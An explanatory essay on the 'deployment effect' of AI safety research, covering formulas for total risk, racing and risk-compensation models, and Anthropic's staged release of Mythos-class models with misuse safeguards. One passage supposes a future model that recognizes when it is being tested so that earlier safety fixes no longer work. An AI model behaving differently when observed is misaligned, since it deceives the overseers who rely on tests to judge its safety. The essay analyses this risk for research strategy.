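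Partial progress reduces the total risk only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by a larger factor than it raises the chance of deployment. If p is the chance of deployment, q is the chance of catastrophe if deployed, and p′ and q′ are the same chances after the safety work, the condition is:

p′/p < q/q′

In the example, the work would have lowered the total risk if the chance of deployment had stayed below 20 percent. It couldn't have raised the total risk if the company had already been at least 50 percent likely to deploy the system, because that chance couldn't have more than doubled. If the company had already been 90 percent likely to deploy, the total risk would have fallen from 18 percent to at most 10 percent.

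The formula assumes that nothing bad happens if the company holds back. But a rival might deploy something dangerous instead. If holding back still leaves a risk r, the total becomes:

Total risk = p × q + (1 − p) × r

With the same figures as before, the safety work reduces the total risk whenever r is above 7.5 percent. If r is 15 percent, the total falls from 15.5 to 12.5 percent. The deployment effect should therefore most worry people who think the world could hold off on building dangerous AI for a while.

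### What keeps a company from deploying AI

A company might decide not to deploy a powerful AI because the AI's failures make it unprofitable. Few people would buy a household robot that occasionally killed babies. The company's leaders might also fear that the AI would kill them. Safety research weakens both reasons. It may also prevent smaller disasters that would have made leaders afraid.

Leaders can accept too much risk even if they estimate it correctly, because they may care about their own deaths but give little weight to everyone else's, or to the generations that would never be born. Suppose a company's leaders will deploy an AI if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent, and safety research reduces that chance from 8 to 4 percent. The company now deploys the AI, so the actual risk rises from zero to 4 percent. Further research that reduces it to 1 percent would help, but the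 world would still be in more danger than if the company had never deployed the AI.

The harm from wider use depends on how AI fails. If AI becomes safer gradually, more research reduces the damage from whatever companies deploy. The worst case is an AI that seems safe until a sudden jump in its abilities. For example, safety research could make early household robots reliable enough to sell well, and the company might expect the next model to be just as safe. But the next model might be able to recognize when people are testing it, and the earlier fixes would no longer work. Without the research, the early robots would have failed in obvious ways and nobody would have paid for a more powerful one. Training that hides faults instead of removing them could produce the same false confidence without a jump in abilities.

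This argument applies more to some kinds of research than others. Companies would try to stop their chatbots from making racist remarks even without outside researchers, so outsiders who work on this probably do little good or harm. Companies are less likely to pay for abstract research that any rival could use. That makes outsiders' abstract research more valuable if it leads to safe AI, but more harmful if it solves the last problem keeping a company from selling an AI that is still dangerous.

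One reason to continue safety research despite these doubts is that it's easier to stop a research program than to start one. A reader replied that the opposite is often true. Once people earn their living from a program, it can be very hard to end, especially if only they have the expertise to judge it.

### Problems that leaders can see

In November 2025 Wei Dai applied similar reasoning to the choice of research problems. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow deployment until somebody solves it. A model that helps people build biological weapons on demand is one such problem for most companies. A problem is "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders are likely to allow deployment before anyone solves it.

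Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment. This leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, so Wei Dai thinks such work has little value for preventing an existential catastrophe and may do harm. Suppose researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of solving an illegible problem. If legible problems delay deployment by five years, the chance of solving it in time is 41 percent. If other researchers solve the legible problems in two years and deployment follows, the chance falls to 19 percent.

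Wei Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. Researchers who do this should then consider moving to another illegible problem, since further work on the first could now do more harm than good.

Illegible problems are hard to illustrate because most readers will doubt that the examples are real. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists several of Wei Dai's candidates. One is that AI systems may coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated after AGI arrives. Another is that AI needs to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on it for safety research. A third is that people tend to neglect risks while trying to do good.

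The main objection in the comments was that legible problems don't reliably stop anyone. One commenter wrote that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler." Carlsmith's move to Anthropic had made Wei Dai uneasy, but another commenter argued that without Carlsmith's help, Anthropic would write a worse document describing how Claude should behave, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

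Wei Dai answered that people could replace "legible" with "actually likely to hold back deployment," and the argument would still work. That is correct, but the argument then applies only to problems that delay a release, and a researcher has to find out which ones those are. Many obvious problems, such as flattery and made-up facts, haven't stopped companies from releasing chatbots to hundreds of millions of people.

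The commenter who discussed Carlsmith thought that the best time to work on existential risks might be when they become legible, because researchers can then demonstrate a problem and test solutions. Under Wei Dai's rule, people might leave a problem just as progress became possible.

### Who will use the research

A related argument is that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and what they use it for. An AI that reliably obeys its users will also obey those who ask it to help build a more dangerous AI. A truthful AI will answer those users' questions accurately, and interpretability tools will help them understand what they are building. This use of AI is easier to imagine now that programmers use coding assistants every day.

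The researcher who makes this argument thinks advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, but he doesn't think faster progress is always worse. He was glad OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because this helped the public come to terms with what was happening. He therefore offers no list of safe topics, but wants researchers to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people are likely to do with them.

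This is useful advice for someone deciding where to work or whether to publish, but it doesn't show that alignment research is a mistake. In a similar debate, one alignment researcher argued that inventing high-containment laboratories wasn't a waste of time just because some laboratories that study dangerous viruses don't take adequate precautions. Some people have to develop good precautions while others persuade or force laboratories to use them.

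### A race in which safety costs speed

A company's decision to deploy also depends on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

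Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams balances two effects. Reducing safety slightly improves its chance of winning, but makes a disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. The effects balance when:

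s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The model has different formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Together, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
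| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more than cutting corners (a higher μ). Having fewer teams usually helps too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

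The model supports safety research more than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a new technique halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, which is mathematically the same as doubling μ. With two hostile teams that know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero. Reducing this loss of speed always helps in the model because the teams' capabilities are fixed before the race begins, so they can't use the technique to build something more powerful.

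### Using safety gains to take more risk

A company can respond to better safety techniques by building more powerful AI. Economists call this risk compensation. According to a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, although many later studies of other safety measures found little or no such effect.

Phil Trammell explores the idea in *Notes on risk compensation* with a model of a single AI company. S is the amount of safety work that others have done, and C is how capable the company makes its AI or how widely it deploys it. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where e is now the mathematical constant of about 2.7. The company gets C + k if everyone survives and nothing if they don't, so k is the value of life without the AI. It chooses C to maximize:

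e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. If k is 0, the company raises C in proportion to S, and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work others do. If life without AI is worth something, safety work makes survival less likely, as the table shows for k = 1. In the last column, the company gains nothing from raising C above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Company's choice of C without a limit | Chance of survival without a limit | Chance of survival if C can't exceed 3 |
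|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

The last column resembles the history of flying. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements therefore led to more deaths by making more people willing to fly, but later ones saved lives because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

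Trammell expects risk compensation to offset only part of most AI safety improvements, and he doesn't claim that the effect is large. One reader pointed out that the effect depends on companies holding back a lot out of fear, which they didn't seem to be doing. Trammell largely agreed but thought this could change as AI became more dangerous. He suggests that researchers focus on greatly improving the safety of systems that companies are about to deploy anyway, without making it equally attractive to deploy far more powerful ones.

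Competition can strengthen the effect. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model in which a breakthrough allows companies to build either equally powerful AI more safely or more powerful AI at the old level of risk. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can wipe out the whole safety gain. The group considers an actual increase in risk highly unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions.

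The model also implies that safety research helps most when companies care little about safety. These companies are already making their AI as powerful as they can, so they can't respond to a safety breakthrough by making it much more powerful. Small safety improvements are more likely to backfire with moderately careful companies, because they have been limiting their AI's power.

A newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), suggests that different kinds of safety progress can have opposite effects. In the model, two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that people can handle without risk. Firms can "pace" themselves by staying at that level, or race beyond it and risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is the same however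 far beyond the safe level they go. The table uses profit figures from one of the paper's examples.

| Risk per unit of time beyond the safe level | Speed of safety research, as a share of the firms' top speed | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | Pacing, but not racing |
| 0.4 | 50% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.4 | 90% | Pacing, but not racing |

A stopgap that makes it less dangerous to go beyond the safe level can move the firms from the first row to the second. They then abandon a safe arrangement and race, and if the race never ends, disaster eventually becomes almost certain. Raising the safe level faster can bring them back to pacing, because they give up less by waiting.

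Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about whether it helps for rivals to see each other's progress. They find that firms have more trouble pacing themselves if they can hide their latest models from each other, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. When firms can see each other's models, they can notice a rival's restraint and return it. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risk.

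### Anthropic's staged release

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of the deployment effect. In April 2026, the company decided not to make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Instead, it gave access to a limited group of organizations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse.

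On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with added safeguards that send queries on some risky topics, such as certain kinds of hacking, to a weaker model. The company described these safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release." Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

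Anthropic's own explanation leaves little doubt that the safeguards led to wider use, but it's less clear whether they increased the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 carefully chosen people could use the restricted model and 10 million could use the public one. The expected harm from misuse would rise unless the average user of the public model were at least 1,000 times less likely to cause serious harm than the average user of the restricted one. The restricted group consisted mainly of defenders, who were already unlikely to cause harm, so the safeguards would have to be very good. But many more people also benefit from the public model.

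The delay itself gave people time to fix security flaws. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, Anthropic reported by May 22 that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Attackers who later got around Fable 5's safeguards would have had fewer flaws to exploit.

The release was also partly reversible. Anthropic apologized to customers for a disruption in access and announced in its *Newsroom* that Fable 5 would return worldwide on July 1. At the same time, the company and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

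Keeping the model restricted would not have kept such abilities from the public for long. Later in the year, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. In the earlier formula, r was well above zero.

The episode partly supports Wei Dai. Misuse for hacking was a problem that Anthropic's leaders could see, and it delayed a release until there was progress on it. Harder questions about misalignment seem to have had less influence. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and the company released Fable 5.2 the following month. But Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the risk was probably low, so the release doesn't show that Anthropic ignored a known danger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model still sends many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable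 models, and that teams with legitimate reasons can apply for adjusted safeguards.

### Why people fix visible problems anyway

Visible problems harm people now. One teacher wrote that for years, Microsoft's Bing image generator would make advertisements for menthol cigarettes aimed at toddlers whenever he asked in class, though it has now begun to refuse. Leaving this fault unfixed to slow deployment would have been pointless, because Microsoft had deployed the system despite it.

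Many people also doubt that competitors will wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a catastrophe would hit every developer equally, whether it had waited or not, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect each developer's decision. If this is right, fear isn't restraining companies much, and safety work can't weaken that restraint much. But Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk does restrain firms, because slowing down makes a leading firm safer.

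*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said that such an agreement was very hard to enforce. Until someone finds a way to enforce one, safety work mostly affects AI that companies were going to deploy anyway.

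Fixing visible problems can also prepare people for less visible ones, as Christiano argued in defense of RLHF. Wei Dai accepts that solving a visible problem can be a necessary step, but asks whether some less visible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on. Institutions can also be reused. For example, the procedures Anthropic developed for checking users and comparing jailbreaks could be useful against dangers other than hacking.

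Safety research may even make companies more cautious. Trammell's reader thought much of this research helps developers agree on how large the risks are. Without that agreement, the developer who expects the least danger is likely to proceed while the others hold back.

People can reduce the deployment effect by describing stopgaps honestly. In Trammell's model with k = 0, a company that correctly understands its safety techniques has a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it believes they are twice as good as they are, it chooses twice as high a C, and its chance falls to 14 percent. A researcher who explains that a technique works only on known attacks, or only on current models, can therefore prevent some of the harm the technique would otherwise cause.

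*Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic warned users of Fable 5 that its precautions were not perfect. But a warning reduces risk only if it changes what people do. Leaders who know about a stopgap's flaws may still deploy the system because they fear a rival more than the flaws.
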